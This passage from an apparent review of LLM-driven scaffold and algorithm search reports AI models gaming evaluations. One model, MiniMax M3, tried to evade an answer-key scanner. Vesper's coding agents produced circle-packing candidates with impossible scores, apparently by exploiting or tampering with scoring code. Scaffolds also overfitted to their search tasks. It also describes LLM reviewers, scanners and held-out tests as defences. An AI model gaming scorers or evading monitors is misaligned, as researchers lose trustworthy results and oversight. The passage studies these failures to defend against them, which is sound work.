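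The arrangement limited the damage from at least one bad crash. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the smaller models, added a faulty routine for checking answers, and 159 of the 160 practice tasks crashed. The harness recorded a score of 0.3 out of 100 and the search continued. The model then fixed the fault and recovered to 45.4, below the 49.7 it had reached earlier.

The model that edits the scaffold can still read the answers to the practice tasks, because it needs to find out why the agent failed. It could copy those answers into the scaffold and get a high practice score. The copied answers would not help with the final tasks, which are different, but the false practice score could still mislead the search.

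The other vulnerability is web access. Some tasks require the agent to find information online, where it may also find answers to public benchmarks. Retrieving one is a loophole, because the harness correctly marks the answer as right. Huang and colleagues therefore scan the output of the web and shell tools for known signs of answer keys. The task scores zero if the agent receives protected material, but an attempt that finds nothing carries no penalty.

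### A second model as inspector

A scan for known patterns can miss a reworded or encoded answer. Huang and colleagues therefore had a second AI system, based on OpenAI's Codex, read the complete record of every run. It concluded that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scanner. The researchers set the model's scores on the affected tasks to zero and recalculated its overall score.

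They don't report how many tasks this affected or how often the scanner and the second system make mistakes. After the correction, MiniMax M3 was fifth with 41.4 points, behind a model with 41.5. One search task is worth about 0.16 points of the overall score, so a single wrong verdict could have changed the order.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a similar inspection into the search. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to edit each candidate, which the harness then scores. A second agent reads the code of every scored candidate and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A candidate that it flags as an exploit can't become a parent.

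Vesper was tested on the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.636. Without the review, some of Vesper's candidates scored more than 10 billion.

A short calculation shows that such scores are impossible. The circles can't cover more than the whole square, so their areas add up to at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size. Each of the 26 circles would then have an area of at most 1/26 and a radius of at most about 0.1107, so no valid arrangement can score above about 2.88.

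Ishibashi and colleagues don't explain how candidates got past the scoring code, so it isn't clear whether the candidates exploited a loophole in it or tampered with it. Both are possible, because the agents' starting files include the scoring code. Each agent works in its own copy of the files, which stops agents from overwriting one another's work but doesn't protect the scoring code in that copy.

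The experiment compared GPT-5.2-Codex with a cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which also did all the reviewing. Each setting had two runs, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. In half of the settings, agents could search a database of earlier attempts. The best valid scores below exclude scores above 3, and the candidate counts are averages per run.

| Model writing the candidates | Database | Review | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
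| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
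| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

These percentages are the share of candidates that the reviewer flagged, which may differ from the share that actually exploited the scoring. Ishibashi and colleagues give no rate for false alarms or missed cases. The table provides a partial check. No score above 2.63599 survived the review, so any false scores the reviewer missed were no higher than the best valid ones.

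Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more often. The cheaper model's count of zero could be too low, since it reviewed its own programs and may have missed exploits, but it produced no impossible scores without the review either. If it had exploited the scoring at the lower of the two rates for GPT-5.2-Codex, the roughly 200 candidates it reviewed without the database would have included about 16 cases. The difference therefore looks real for this problem, although two models and one problem are weak evidence for a general rule. The experiment didn't include random mutation, so it can't show whether programs written by models exploit scoring more often than randomly changed ones.

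The table doesn't support the paper's further claim that the review improved the results for GPT-5.2-Codex. Once the impossible scores are removed, the best score without the review is at least as good as the best score with it in all four comparisons. The review used part of the token budget, so the search with GPT-5.2-Codex produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

The searches without a review did surprisingly well. Vesper kept five separate populations of at most five programs each and chose 70% of parents from the top fifth, which in a full population means the single best program. It copied the best programs to neighbouring populations after every 50 candidates. A program with an unbeatable false score should therefore have become the main parent everywhere within about 200 candidates. The good solutions may have appeared before that, or an agent may have read a faulty parent and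 repaired it, which random mutation would hardly ever do. Ishibashi and colleagues don't trace how the best solutions arose.

A simpler defence would have worked at least as well for this problem. A separate program can take the positions and radii of the 26 circles, check all 325 pairs for overlap and confirm that every circle is inside the square. A reviewer can help when there is no answer to recheck, as with a running time, or when it matters how a program finds its answer. For example, a candidate containing a stored copy of the best known arrangement would correctly pass the separate check, but a researcher looking for a new algorithm would want to reject it.

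### Tasks kept out of the search

Another defence is to test the final program on tasks that played no part in the search, as Smith and colleagues did with student programs in 2015. Yu and colleagues used this defence to evaluate agents that write secure code. In SecRepoBench, one of their benchmarks, an agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ program. The result must pass ordinary tests and withstand an attack, which the agent can't see while it works.

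Each method evolved a scaffold on 30 tasks. Yu and colleagues then tested each scaffold on tasks with kinds of crash that had not occurred during the search. The figures are changes in the share of secure solutions, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Tasks used in the search | New kinds of crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting for working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Rewriting for security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
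| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined score | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine lost its whole gain on the new tasks, and even Yu and colleagues' system kept only 55% of its gain. On BaxBench, a second benchmark where agents write the server side of web applications, Yu and colleagues' system kept 50%. With 30 tasks, each task counts for 3.3 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. But the larger losses suggest that the scaffolds were considerably tailored to the particular tasks used in the search. This is a mild loophole, since the harness scored those tasks correctly, and nobody would have noticed it from the search scores.

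Yu and colleagues also changed how the search weighs working code against secure code. These goals can conflict, as when GenProg made a web server survive an attack by removing a feature. Yu and colleagues choose the final scaffold by the lower of its two scores. A scaffold that produces working code on 40% of tasks and secure code on 100% has the same average as one that manages 70% on both, but the second is chosen because its lower score is 70% rather than 40%. This discourages gaining security by removing features, but only if the ordinary tests use those features.

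One of Yu and colleagues' scoring rules could reward a candidate for overloading the test machines. When they attributed a task's failure to the machines, such as a timeout while large programs were being rebuilt and the processor was overloaded, they left the task out of the run instead of counting it as a failure. This is fair if the candidate had nothing to do with the delay, but a candidate can cause the overload by starting too many processes. A candidate that solves 20 of 30 tasks scores 67%, but if three of its failures are left out as timeouts, it scores 20 out of 27, or 74%.
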